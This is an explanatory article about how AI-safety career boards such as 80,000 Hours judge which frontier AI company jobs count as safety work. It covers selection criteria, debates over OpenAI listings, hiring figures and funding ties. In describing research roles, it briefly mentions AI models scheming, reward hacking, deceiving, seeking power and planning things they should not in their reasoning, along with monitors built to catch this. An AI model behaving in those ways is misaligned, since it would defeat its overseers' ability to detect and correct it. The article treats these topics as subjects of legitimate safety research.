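# How career advisers and job boards decide which AI company roles count as safety work

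## The job boards, the advisers and the jobs they sort

Several nonprofits help people who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) find work that reduces those dangers. Some keep job boards, which list selected vacancies at other employers. Others run courses or give one-on-one career advice. Many of the vacancies they consider are at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most capable general AI models.

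Frontier AI companies are hard for career advisers to assess because they do much of the research on keeping AI systems under control while also racing to build the systems that might escape it. 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". According to the review, some jobs at these companies may be among the best anywhere for lowering the risk and others may be extremely harmful, so the advice is useful only to readers who can tell which jobs are which.

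### Who gives the advice

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. It publishes a curated board of publicly advertised vacancies and long reviews of particular career paths, and offers free one-to-one advice. The board covers several global problems, but 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it had narrowed its main focus to a safe transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. According to its *Half-year update* for late 2025, it had 50 primary staff, 12 of them in the career services team, which handles the job board, the advising and some headhunting. 80,000 Hours told applicants in a 2026 hiring notice that an adviser takes 10 to 12 calls a week.

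Probably Good also combines a job board with career guides and individual advice, but covers more causes. In the board's first week, Probably Good said that 80,000 Hours had more roles concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), while its own board leaned towards areas such as global health. By January 2026 the board had grown to more than 1,200 roles, according to *Probably Good's Quick takes* (2026).

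*The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists jobs, fellowships, internships and courses for followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Most of its entries come from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. AISafety.com is a directory of courses, communities, funders and vacancies. Its *About us* page lists 1.25 salaried employees, many volunteers and about $100,000 a year from a grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The site has taken its vacancies from the 80,000 Hours board, which would explain why its *Jobs* list of early March 2026 included jobs in animal welfare and lead poisoning as well as AI.

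BlueDot Impact mainly trains people. It began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its free courses, and its alumni include people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. It also funds career changes. BlueDot claims that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, though that figure depends on which roles count as impactful. It advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve, not from the jobs that happen to be open. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Working on AI Safety*, a page on BlueDot's older course site, once offered its own job board and now sends readers to the one at 80,000 Hours.

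Job boards don't always assess vacancies independently. When 80,000 Hours accepts a vacancy at OpenAI, the same vacancy can appear on the Opportunities Board and on AISafety.com without anyone assessing it again, so the criteria 80,000 Hours publishes affect more than its own readers. Other boards define the field differently. AI Safety Careers, a small newer site, invites employers to submit roles in "responsible AI or frontier AI" as well as in safety and governance, so its users will see a broader view of the field.

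### Safety roles, capabilities roles and the ones in between

A safety role is a job whose main purpose is to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. The Opportunities Board has listed a typical example, a research post at OpenAI on "chain of thought monitorability". Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers in this area study whether people or other software can read that reasoning and detect when a model is planning something it should not.

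Safety roles need not be research. In its career review, 80,000 Hours picks out four families of risk-reducing work at frontier companies:

- technical safety research and engineering, which includes alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it)
- some governance research and advocacy
- the design and running of company policies for releasing models safely
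- information security, such as protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it

The vacancies on AISafety.com's list show how broadly safety work can be defined. In early 2026 they included openings at Anthropic for a manager of policy on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and for a corporate security lead.

A capabilities role is a job whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful or to bring more powerful ones sooner. Research jobs on OpenAI's Synthetic RL team are a clear example. The team has advertised for researchers to develop new methods of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a score. These methods use simulators and machine-generated feedback. Because the definition depends on a job's effect, it can also include jobs outside research. 80,000 Hours argues that people who sell products,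 raise money or recruit staff at AI companies also speed up progress, because a more successful company builds bigger models faster. In its review, it places "the overwhelming majority" of roles at frontier companies in the group that probably accelerates AI.

Borderline roles have both a plausible safety purpose and a plausible commercial or capabilities effect. Another vacancy on AISafety.com's list, Anthropic's "Research Engineer, Offensive Security, Safeguards", is an example. Safeguards roles prevent or detect misuse of a company's deployed models, and an engineer who knows how a model could help a hacker is well placed to block that help. The same engineer also makes the product safer to sell, and may produce tests that colleagues can later use to improve the model's hacking skill. Readers cannot tell from the job title which effect is largest. Support jobs can be just as hard to classify.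 80,000 Hours guesses that an operations job is often useful if it helps a safety team work with the rest of the company, even though operations jobs look commercial.

Career capital means the skills, connections, credentials and experience that let someone do more good later. 80,000 Hours lists a vacancy on its board because the work helps with a major problem, because it builds career capital for such work, or often for both reasons. The Opportunities Board labels individual entries with the same two "routes to impact". The career capital argument is strong for jobs at frontier companies, where an employee learns how the newest systems behave, meets many of the people who will shape the technology, and gains a famous name for their CV. 80,000 Hours thinks that, early in a career, this can matter more than the direct impact of a junior job.

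It also lists drawbacks. A newcomer may drop well-founded worries purely because of social pressure from colleagues. Owning shares in the company may concern a later employer that values independence, such as a government or an outside evaluator of AI models. High pay, in packages that reward staying, makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. People bound by such agreements cannot speak freely, which makes their experience less useful to the safety field.

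Safetywashing, a word modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting work as safety work when it does little for safety or mainly serves capabilities or public relations. The charge concerns the work's effect, so it can be true of a job even if the person doing it is sincere. Some critics apply it to nearly all of the companies' safety work. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the vast majority of this work "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of ever larger models. If so, there are very few safety roles for job boards to list. 80,000 Hours guesses instead that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, but concedes that people dispute which research does.

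### What the companies are hiring for

The best public overview of the vacancies comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In its newsletter article *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorised the open roles listed on the companies' hiring pages in early March 2026. "Go-to-market" roles, meaning sales and related work, were the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

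| Share of open roles, early March 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 31% | 28% |
| Go-to-market a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (technical roles) | 11% | 17% |
| Research | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI had 21 openings connected with its own computer chips, which Denain and Hutcheson give as 3% of its listed roles. That implies about 700 openings in all, so their percentages for sales and research work out to around 200 and perhaps 50 openings.

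None of these rows counts safety jobs. The research share presumably includes both the monitorability researcher and the Synthetic RL researcher, but it would exclude a security engineer or policy manager whose job has a real safety purpose. Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to staffing, because one posting may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 openings may already be large or may not exist yet. Google DeepMind is even harder to compare because Google's existing sales force sells its models, and those jobs do not appear among DeepMind's.

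Someone searching OpenAI's hiring page for safety work can quickly pass over hundreds of vacancies if they accept that selling AI is not a way to make it safer. The difficult decisions are about the much smaller number of research, security, policy and safeguards posts, which often have similar titles. In March, for instance, Anthropic's page listed openings on teams that build practice environments for training models in new skills. An outsider could easily mistake these for test environments in which researchers check a model for dangerous behaviour.

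### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about these jobs often slide between three separate questions.

*What does the work do?* The answer depends on the job, and sometimes on the company too. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful AI systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, but that this is very much not true of working in its communications department. The value of the communications job depends on whether the company's success is good for the world.

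*Should this person take it?* The answer depends on the applicant. According to 80,000 Hours, someone is a better fit for a frontier company if they understand AI risk very well, think for themselves, resist social pressure, can follow tight security practices and are ready, financially and psychologically, to quit. Their other options matter too, since government institutes, nonprofits and universities now offer more safety work than they used to. An information security post could easily pass the first question and still be the wrong job for someone who couldn't afford to quit.

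People can agree that a role advances AI capabilities and still disagree about whether to take it. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take such roles. The 11 replies covered a range of views, and 80,000 Hours warned that some of them might contradict its own advice.

An adviser on a call can ask about savings, motives and plans, while a job board publishes the same notice to everybody. Suppose an engineer wants to spend two years in a capabilities role, learn how the largest models work, and then move to a safety nonprofit. 80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but it does not say the reasoning is always wrong. An adviser who knew the engineer well might agree to the plan. That alone would not justify advertising the job to thousands of strangers, most of whom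 have no such plan. Readers will also take a notice on a selective board as some kind of approval, and 80,000 Hours and its critics have clashed over whether readers should take OpenAI listings as approval of the company itself.

### Who has a stake in the answer

A candidate who misjudges a role could spend years speeding up the AI development they fear, or turn down what 80,000 Hours thinks is probably one of the highest-impact jobs for the right person. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for risk-reducing ones, so a candidate may have to judge a second job that no board has looked at.

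AI companies need applicants from these boards because safety roles are hard to fill. The roles require technical skill, often years of experience, and a detailed understanding of the risks. Readers of these boards are unusually likely to have that understanding. Being listed on a respected board probably also improves a company's reputation among these readers, which is part of what worries critics of safetywashing.

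A job board depends mainly on readers trusting its selection, and it can lose that trust by listing too many or too few roles. Any board that values placements also has some reason to list generously. 80,000 Hours, for example, surveyed 91 organisations about its board's usefulness when it updated its estimates of how many people the board had placed. It also discloses, in a note to its career review, that Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The disclosure is no evidence that this tie has affected any listing, but it gives readers a reason to want criteria they can check.

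## How a role gets onto a job board

80,000 Hours describes its selection procedure in its job board's FAQ. Staff find vacancies, review them and publish the ones that pass. 80,000 Hours regularly checks the vacancy pages of a list of employers it keeps, and also hears about roles from experts, its own staff and anyone who sends in a link.

The board takes only advertised jobs, so it misses a lot of senior hiring at small organisations. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, estimates in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies* that over 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public advertisement. Frontier companies advertise more jobs than anyone at 80,000 Hours has time to read, so the board may also under-represent large organisations, according to the FAQ.

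When 80,000 Hours knows the employer and the type of role well, a reviewer normally looks at the details of a vacancy for less than a minute. If the employer is unfamiliar or the role is unclear, the reviewer takes longer and sometimes consults outside experts or colleagues who know the area.

80,000 Hours knows Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI better than almost any other employers, so it presumably gives most of their vacancies the short look. A minute is enough to read the title, the team's name and the main duties, but not to find out what the team has published or whether it gets the resources it needs. Even at a minute each, the roughly 700 vacancies OpenAI had in early March 2026 would take nearly twelve hours to review, and staff probably discard most of them on the title alone. 80,000 Hours therefore makes the important decisions earlier, when it settles which teams and types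 of role it will accept from a company.

### The two grounds and the bar

A role can qualify through its direct contribution or through career capital. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), Barnes writes that the organisation's job board has always had an impact "bar". He accepts that any bar will exclude some people's best option, but it gives readers a clearer idea of which jobs 80,000 Hours thinks are best.

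Career capital is such a broad ground for listing a job that, read literally, it would admit nearly any technical job at a frontier company, including the research posts on OpenAI's Synthetic RL team, since few places teach more about advanced AI. 80,000 Hours now excludes such jobs under a separate policy on capabilities roles, which it adopted after defending nearly the opposite position. It still lists junior jobs in global health and animal welfare for the skills they teach, though it has stopped listing experienced roles in those areas. A capabilities job would teach more about AI than a junior job at a health charity, so 80,000 Hours must be excluding it because of the harm it might do while someone builds those skills, rather than because it builds too little career capital.

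Staff also rate roles, and the ratings affect the order in which readers see them. One of the board's sorting options, "Recent Ranked", gives each role this score:

1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^1.8

By the tenth working day, a role has about one sixty-third of its first-day score. Another option, "Ranked", uses an exponent of 1.1, which leaves the same role with about one thirteenth of its score and keeps highly rated vacancies near the top for longer. The FAQ doesn't explain how staff rate roles. In August 2026, readers of the board's *Jobs* page could also show only highlighted roles or hide those listed for career development.

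### Endorsing the role and not the organisation

80,000 Hours says that a listing endorses the role, not the organisation, its overall mission or its other vacancies. It defends this rule by saying that people at a large organisation do many different things, some good and some bad. It adds that powerful companies and governments are often the most important players in the problems it cares about, and that socially minded people would be hasty to ignore every job there.

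The rule has limits. 80,000 Hours thinks it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good". In close cases, it prefers an employer whose overall effect is positive, because working for a harmful employer can change a person's values or signal support for its harmful work.

The rule depends on separating what an employee does from what the company does. This is easiest for security roles, since even a reckless company has commercial reasons to protect its model.

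Policy jobs are harder to separate from the employer, because an employee who lobbies for a company usually promotes its position. In a note to its career review, 80,000 Hours argues that governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, but warns of a conflict of interest, since the companies are helping write the rules for themselves and their competitors.

In autumn 2026, Rob Wiblin, who presents 80,000 Hours' podcast, accused Anthropic in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* of quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would make it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. Under the draft, to stop a run, the Commerce Secretary would have to take a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and any order would expire after 45 days. An applicant for a policy job at Anthropic would want to know whether the job involved promoting that bill.

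80,000 Hours' wording on policy roles is inconsistent. Its board labels the company listings "AI safety, policy & security roles only". But beneath that label on the Anthropic page, in a copy from 24 November 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that it is "only confident in recommending" the company's safety and security roles, with no mention of policy. Perhaps 80,000 Hours counts the policy jobs it lists as safety work, but a reader can't tell which policy jobs qualify.

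### How many company jobs pass

On 11 November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, all under the same restrictive label. The board excluded most of the three companies' jobs, but it still listed 95 in total, and their counts were the three highest on its page of organisations. The US Government had 15 listings and the UK Government had 14. Of two groups that specialise in AI safety research, FAR AI had 17 and Redwood Research had 5.

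Figures from March 2026 give a rough idea of how selective the 80,000 Hours job board is. On 13 March it listed 30 roles at OpenAI, about 4% of the roughly 700 openings implied by Denain and Hutcheson's count from earlier that month. The share could be nearer 5%, because the 700 comes from a rounded percentage and the two counts may treat a job offered in several cities differently.

OpenAI's count fell only from 30 to 28 between March and November. OpenAI's total hiring may have changed as well, so the counts don't show whether 80,000 Hours became more or less selective. Anthropic's count may be higher because it advertises more jobs in safety, policy and security, rather than because 80,000 Hours judges its roles more leniently.

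### From career capital to safety roles only

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours was much more open to company jobs that had little to do with safety. Its career review described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety", though it wasn't sure that any of them was balancing success and caution well. 80,000 Hours already put career capital first for people early in their careers, because it thought a junior employee was unlikely to have much impact either way.

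The 2023 review did conclude that broadly advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful, because it leaves less time to deal with the risks. But it also gave several reasons why some capabilities work might be harmless or even helpful:

- The line between capabilities and safety research is fuzzy, and people have a poor record of predicting which research will help safety.
- If the existing companies move quickly, less cautious competitors may find it harder to enter the field.
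- Some work makes current models more useful without making them more dangerous, and people could use those models to reduce risk.
- A delay now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, because the supply of computing power would keep growing in the meantime.

These arguments are weaker as reasons to list a particular job. The first is an argument for uncertainty, and it applies equally to work that might turn out worse than expected. The second holds only if the existing companies are more careful than their replacements would be, which 80,000 Hours admitted was hard to judge from outside. Still, it guessed that it was right to recommend some roles that could harmfully advance capabilities, though it said it could easily change its mind. It warned against a fairly short list of jobs: some technical work, such as making the training of very large models more efficient, along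 with marketing, commercialisation and fundraising.

The board's listings reflected this view. Critics objected to some of them, such as an IT support job at OpenAI and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" job at Anthropic, whose duties included documenting good practice for customers' tasks. 80,000 Hours removed the prompt engineering job in early 2024 after deciding that it fell below the bar, but it kept the same view. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, said that even a non-safety role at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers. According to a quotation in the discussions under Barnes's comments, he called this the core reason for listing such roles.

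In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review because, it said, events over the previous year had made it more concerned about people working for frontier companies. Several senior safety staff had just left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support.

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (3 July 2024), Raemon, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for 80,000 Hours to stop advertising any OpenAI jobs. He accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and of failing to prioritise meaningful work on existential safety. He also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but thought the case there was less clear.

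Barnes replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety, and that he had already reduced its listings after the previous month's news stories. The board used to accept OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety, but now took only information security and direct safety work. He also turned down some OpenAI roles that sounded like safety work because he wasn't confident that they were. He would not remove the company entirely because he still expected the remaining jobs to be good opportunities to do important work.

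Raemon and Barnes largely agreed about OpenAI's conduct but disagreed about how much it should count against an individual job, and especially about whether Barnes could trust OpenAI's descriptions of its alignment teams. Raemon thought Barnes's position on security jobs was at least reasonable.

80,000 Hours published its new career review in August 2024 and warned against many more jobs than it had in the old one. It advised readers to avoid jobs in product, design, communications, human resources, sales and operations, as well as research on more powerful models, unless they trusted the company enough to feel "awesome" about it as a force for good. It still did not rule out capabilities work for everyone.

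The board has since become stricter than the review. Geoffrey Miller, a critic, thought it was still advertising capabilities jobs. Barnes replied that "our policy is to not post capabilities roles at the frontier companies", asked Miller for examples, and conceded that the board could make mistakes. This policy covers all the frontier companies, whereas the 2024 cuts were a response to OpenAI in particular. Barnes also said that he would not post a job that someone would have to do badly to have a positive impact.

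A job board has more reason to be strict than a review does, because someone browsing vacancies may see only a job title and an "apply" button.

### Changes since October 2026

80,000 Hours became more hostile to the companies in autumn 2026, but it kept listing their jobs. Wiblin argued in his November article that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all had serious scandals within a few weeks. By 24 November, 80,000 Hours was warning readers on the board's Anthropic page to take a safety role at a frontier company only if they had a "confident case" for its impact and had discussed it with others. The same page listed 38 roles, one fewer than on 11 November.

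These positions are compatible if people inside the companies can still reduce the danger. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, published on 30 November, Luisa Rodriguez, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked people to push AI companies to slow down "from both the inside and the outside". She also passed on the views of Claire Zabel, who leads work at the funder Coefficient Giving on projects that could help if there is little time left. Zabel thinks most people should influence AI companies, influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that pays off quickly. She also thinks that how people already at a frontier company use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there.

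Zabel's argument about employees' voices partly conflicts with selecting jobs by their duties. An engineer who trains larger models can object to a reckless release, and might get more attention than someone in the policy department. If employees' voices mattered most, 80,000 Hours would have some reason to list capabilities roles again. It has not done so, and caution makes practical sense because the engineer's contribution to larger models is fairly certain, while nobody can know in advance whether the engineer will speak up or whether managers will listen.

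### What other boards accept

Other boards set different limits, and some rely on 80,000 Hours to set the limits for them.

| Board | Main sources of vacancies | Frontier company roles |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Employers' pages, experts, staff, submissions | Safety, policy and security only |
| Effective Altruism Opportunities Board | Mostly 80,000 Hours and Probably Good | Largely depends on those two boards |
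| AISafety.com | Has used the 80,000 Hours board | Follows 80,000 Hours for those listings |
| AI Safety Careers | Employers' pages, recruitment software, other public sources, submissions | Technical roles in general |

AI Safety Careers takes the most permissive approach. Its published scope includes jobs in compliance and "responsible AI", as well as "technical roles at frontier AI labs", which need not have a safety purpose. By that standard, the Synthetic RL posts at OpenAI would qualify. AI Safety Careers acknowledges that not every role it lists is purely about safety, and it tries to categorise the roles and add short notes on their relevance. In May 2026, its *Curated AI safety and governance jobs* page had 504 active roles.

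This approach lets job seekers find borderline roles that a stricter board would leave out, and judge those roles for themselves. But AI Safety Careers promises to add context only "when possible", so readers may have to do the hardest part of the assessment alone. 80,000 Hours does more of the assessment in advance, so its readers have to accept a judgement that someone may have made in under a minute.

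Probably Good differs from 80,000 Hours mainly in the range of problems it covers. Barnes recommends the 80,000 Hours board to people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, and suggests that people who are less sure will find more variety elsewhere. A job seeker can't tell from this comparison of causes whether Probably Good would be more or less strict about a particular vacancy at OpenAI.

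80,000 Hours describes the Opportunities Board as more specifically focused on effective altruist organisations, but the board also includes roles at other employers, such as one at OpenAI on chain of thought monitorability.

### When boards reuse each other's listings

Three boards can list the same OpenAI vacancy even though only one of them reviewed it. If two of the boards copied it from 80,000 Hours, their listings add little evidence that the job is good.

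Boards that reuse another board's listings also repeat its omissions. When 80,000 Hours stopped accepting loosely safety-related jobs at OpenAI, boards that relied on it would have lost a source of those jobs. Raemon asked 80,000 Hours and similar job placement services to drop OpenAI, but a decision by 80,000 Hours alone would have removed many of the listings from other boards. If staff at 80,000 Hours missed a good vacancy, the other boards could miss it too.

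A copied listing can also omit a warning that appeared with the original. The short entry for OpenAI's monitorability job on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* gave the title, employer, city and hours, and labelled the job "AI safety & policy", but it had no warning about OpenAI. Both boards also use AI to write their job summaries, so a reader may be seeing an AI-condensed version of the employer's own advertisement. Anyone who wants to know why a role qualified will need to read the original listing and the team's page.

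When 80,000 Hours narrowed its range of causes in July 2026, it coordinated with the Opportunities Board, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, a board for animal welfare jobs, so that they could keep supporting the affected employers. This coordination helps prevent gaps in coverage but does not provide a second opinion on the company roles that 80,000 Hours accepts.

### Funding and personal ties

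80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is linked by marriage to Anthropic's president. In November 2026 Rodriguez added that Coefficient Giving also funds some of the groups she was recommending to people who want to work on AI safety. Her recommendations included METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and the Midas Project, which tells the public what AI companies are doing. The copy of the board from 11 November lists six open roles at Coefficient Giving itself.

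These ties don't all favour the companies. Anthropic's president, as a shareholder, benefits when the company hires good people, but Coefficient Giving also supports organisations that compete with Anthropic for the same people or campaign for tighter rules. Since 2023, 80,000 Hours has narrowed the range of company jobs it accepts and criticised the companies, including Anthropic, more sharply, which is hard to explain as simple favouritism.

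None of this rules out a smaller bias, such as giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on a borderline role. 80,000 Hours publishes all its current listings in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can compare them with each company's vacancies and see which jobs are missing. But they can't tell whether a reviewer rejected a missing job or never saw it. To check for bias, they would need a record of the rejected jobs and the reasons.

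## Judging a role by its duties and its team

A job board first checks whether a company role targets a severe risk, meaning one that could cause catastrophic harm, such as a model escaping human control or helping somebody make a biological weapon. A reviewer with a minute for each vacancy has to judge this from the employer's list of duties and its description of the team.

The employer wrote both texts, partly to attract applicants. A reviewer can misjudge a role by misreading an accurate advertisement, or by carefully reading one that is misleading.

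### The recommended families and their lookalikes

80,000 Hours recommends four kinds of work at frontier companies because it thinks each one addresses a weakness that makes an AI catastrophe more likely. It argues that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer is making the world more dangerous overall. It also thinks much of this work goes better inside a company, where safety researchers get stronger models and more computing power, and people who design release rules can talk to those who will have to follow them.

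Each family has lookalikes among the jobs that 80,000 Hours advises against by default.

| Recommended family | Weakness it addresses | Lookalikes to avoid by default |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research and engineering | Alignment methods may not keep up with more powerful systems | Research on more powerful models, through greater scale, new architectures, better training algorithms or hardware |
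| Some governance research and advocacy | Laws and institutions may fail to contain the risk | Communications, marketing |
| Company policies for safe release | A company's own rules may fail to contain the risk | Product, business |
| Information security | Thieves or other attackers may get hold of powerful models | General operations |

Few people would mistake the other jobs it advises against, such as sales, for safety work.

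Job titles often don't show which column a vacancy belongs in. "Policy" is especially confusing because it can mean three different jobs at a frontier company: writing rules for how the model should behave, writing rules for what customers may do with it, or representing the company's views on legislation. Only the last is policy work in the ordinary political sense.

### How Barnes and Raemon read the same advertisement

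In July 2024, Barnes defended the board against Raemon's call to drop OpenAI and explained how he reads the company's advertisements. He had started to judge the jobs mainly by their teams, and he went through three of them.

- **Alignment Science:** OpenAI described the team as working on ways to make AI systems follow human intent reliably, even once people can no longer supervise them directly. Barnes was excited for people to work there.
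- **Preparedness:** OpenAI gave this team the task of identifying, tracking and preparing for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Barnes thought it was good for people to join.
- **Safety Systems:** Barnes thought these roles depended on the problem. He definitely wanted people to look for unknown kinds of harm and new ways for models to fail, but he saw a risk of safety work blending into product work, and said the board might need to be more selective.

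He also said he would reconsider his view of a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, if its research didn't match its description, or if OpenAI rewrote its goal to focus less on safety. He didn't feel able to give a probability that a role was fake. His view rested on not expecting the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies".

Raemon looked at the duties instead. OpenAI's advertisement for an Alignment Science researcher asked for someone to write fast code for training models, run experiments, and build interfaces and systems for handling human data. It also mentioned designing new ways to use language models in alignment research, but Raemon thought that was only useful if OpenAI meant something important by "alignment research". He thought it 60% likely that the job was closer to a capabilities role that gave "token lip service" to alignment. He asked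 Barnes how anyone would know if OpenAI created unhelpful jobs and labelled them "alignment" anyway.

Raemon could be right even if OpenAI were honest. He described three situations that are very hard to tell apart from outside. In the first, a company studies today's models and learns things that will help it control much more capable ones. In the second, it sincerely tries to do this but overestimates how much it is learning. In the third, it calls its work alignment because that is good public relations. Barnes's trust in the team descriptions helps only with the third, because an honest team that had chosen the wrong research would still describe itself as an alignment team. Raemon thought 80,000 Hours had a responsibility to form its own opinion of the research.

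Barnes had good reason to look at the team. Almost every machine learning job involves writing training code and running experiments, so those duties are weak evidence for whether a role is safety or capabilities work. Raemon said his 60% came from what he knew about OpenAI, and someone who trusted the company more could have read the same duties and guessed 20%.

Barnes's conditions for changing his mind are less convincing. A new employee could spend a year on a team before its failure to publish counted against it. A new team has no research to check, and some useful work, especially in security, is too sensitive to publish. Even a good publication record would not settle Raemon's doubt, because a team could publish sound papers about making models follow instructions without making progress on controlling a system smarter than its supervisors. Barnes could use his conditions to identify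 a team that had stopped doing safety work, but probably not one with a mistaken idea of what safety work is.

Raemon didn't offer a better test. He admitted that he also needed to work out what would persuade him that a job was more real than he thought. He wanted a board to consider whether each team might be deceiving itself or might not be competent enough. Judging that takes far more than a minute and requires a lot of inside knowledge. A board could do this for a few teams that advertise often, but not for every vacancy.

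Geoffrey Miller, who accused the board of advertising capabilities jobs, also made a broader objection. He sees no serious reason to think anyone can reliably align a superintelligent AI, and he argued that if nobody can, all safety research at companies trying to build one is safetywashing, whatever the duties. Another commenter replied that there are real proposals, such as using aligned systems to help align more powerful successors. A reviewer can't settle that dispute by reading job advertisements, so any board that lists alignment jobs is assuming that Miller is wrong.

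### The same teams in 2026

Barnes's conditions can be applied to OpenAI's later advertisements. *Researcher, Alignment Science*, which was online in June 2026, describes the team as studying "intent alignment", which means training models to understand what users are really asking for, act on it within safety constraints, check what they did and admit their limitations. OpenAI still wants methods that work as models become more capable, but the description no longer mentions systems that people can't directly supervise.

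Barnes could reasonably see this as a weaker safety goal, because a model that understands what its users want is also a better product. Raemon had complained in 2024 that OpenAI used "alignment" to mean something close to short-term capabilities. But OpenAI mentions broader work on "value alignment" alongside this team's, so it may have given some of the harder questions to other people.

But the duties are more convincing than they were in 2024. The researcher will develop tests for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and for scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate). The team has also studied "confessions", in which a model learns to report honestly what was wrong with an answer it has given. OpenAI wants the researcher to produce publishable work, and the confessions research suggests that the team would meet Barnes's condition on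 publishing.

Judged by these duties, it is a safety role, but an applicant can't tell how much time goes to each problem. The list also includes hallucination, where a model makes things up, and failures to follow instructions. Someone who spent two years on those would mainly be making ChatGPT more reliable. OpenAI also expects the researcher to put successful methods into its deployed models. The differential progress test covers whether that speeds up AI.

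The Preparedness team has changed less. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, the team measures the growing abilities of frontier models and keeps safeguards "on track to adequately address extreme threats". OpenAI also says that reducing these risks is vital if it is to keep deploying models safely. A company that needs safeguards to release its products has a reason to pay for them, so this commercial motive needn't put an applicant off.

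The label "Safety Systems" has become too broad to be much use. OpenAI has used it for jobs building tests for power-seeking AI, writing rules on hacking, tracking product launches and studying how the public wants models to behave. Even one team within it, Model Policy, covers catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and multimodal safety (for models that handle images or sound as well as text), according to OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*. An employee there could do valuable work on teen safety without ever working on the risks that 80,000 Hours has in mind.

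### When the duties settle the matter

OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is the clearest safety role among the company's advertisements. The senior researcher will build "worst-case demonstrations" of how AI could go wrong, turn them into repeatable tests for deception and power-seeking, and then study why safety measures break. This would be an odd description of a capabilities job, because the work produces evidence that the company's own models are dangerous.

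The qualifications support this reading. OpenAI suggests at least four years in AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), security research or a related safety field. The Alignment Science advertisement suggests experience in reinforcement learning and mentions programming contests and maths competitions, which a capabilities team would value just as much. Qualifications are useful evidence because a company presumably has to choose between candidates on the skills it lists, whereas it can add a line about its mission to any advertisement.

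Applicants still won't know how much of their work the public will see. OpenAI asks for influential "internal or external papers", so a researcher could meet that requirement without publishing anything.

Anthropic has advertised a research job on reward models that is much harder to classify. A reward model learns from people's ratings to score another model's answers, and the company then trains the other model to get higher scores. Anthropic presents the job as a chance to work on important open problems in alignment, but it also wants "concrete improvements in both model capabilities and safety". Raemon worried about capabilities work with an alignment label, but Anthropic states both aims openly here. A board that excludes capabilities roles should list this one only if it has a separate reason to think the safety benefits are larger, because Anthropic doesn't rank the two aims in the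 advertisement.

### Engineers who build the tests

Evaluation infrastructure is the software that runs large numbers of tests on AI models. The person behind AI Safety Careers has named it as one of the hardest kinds of work to classify, along with model security and the systems that handle human feedback data. It is hard to classify because the same software can run both a test for deception and a coding test, and researchers could use the coding results to decide which experimental model to develop further.

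Whether a testing role counts as safety work depends on what the tests measure and who acts on the results. The misalignment researcher at OpenAI will also build "automated tools and infrastructure" to attack the company's products on a large scale. That is safety work because the researcher's team looks for misalignment. An engineer on a general testing platform might write very similar code, so a job board would need to know which teams used it before listing the job.

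OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is harder to classify. The Agent Safety team tries to make severe unintended outcomes less likely when AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision. It creates training environments from real failures so that agents learn to make better decisions, but it also wants to preserve their ability to act "effectively and autonomously". Teaching an agent not to delete a company's records makes it safer, but also means more companies will buy it.

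The stated goal is serious enough to justify listing the role. But a potentially fatal accident and a spreadsheet error could both count as real-world failures, so an applicant should ask which failures the team has worked on recently.

### Three cyber policy jobs

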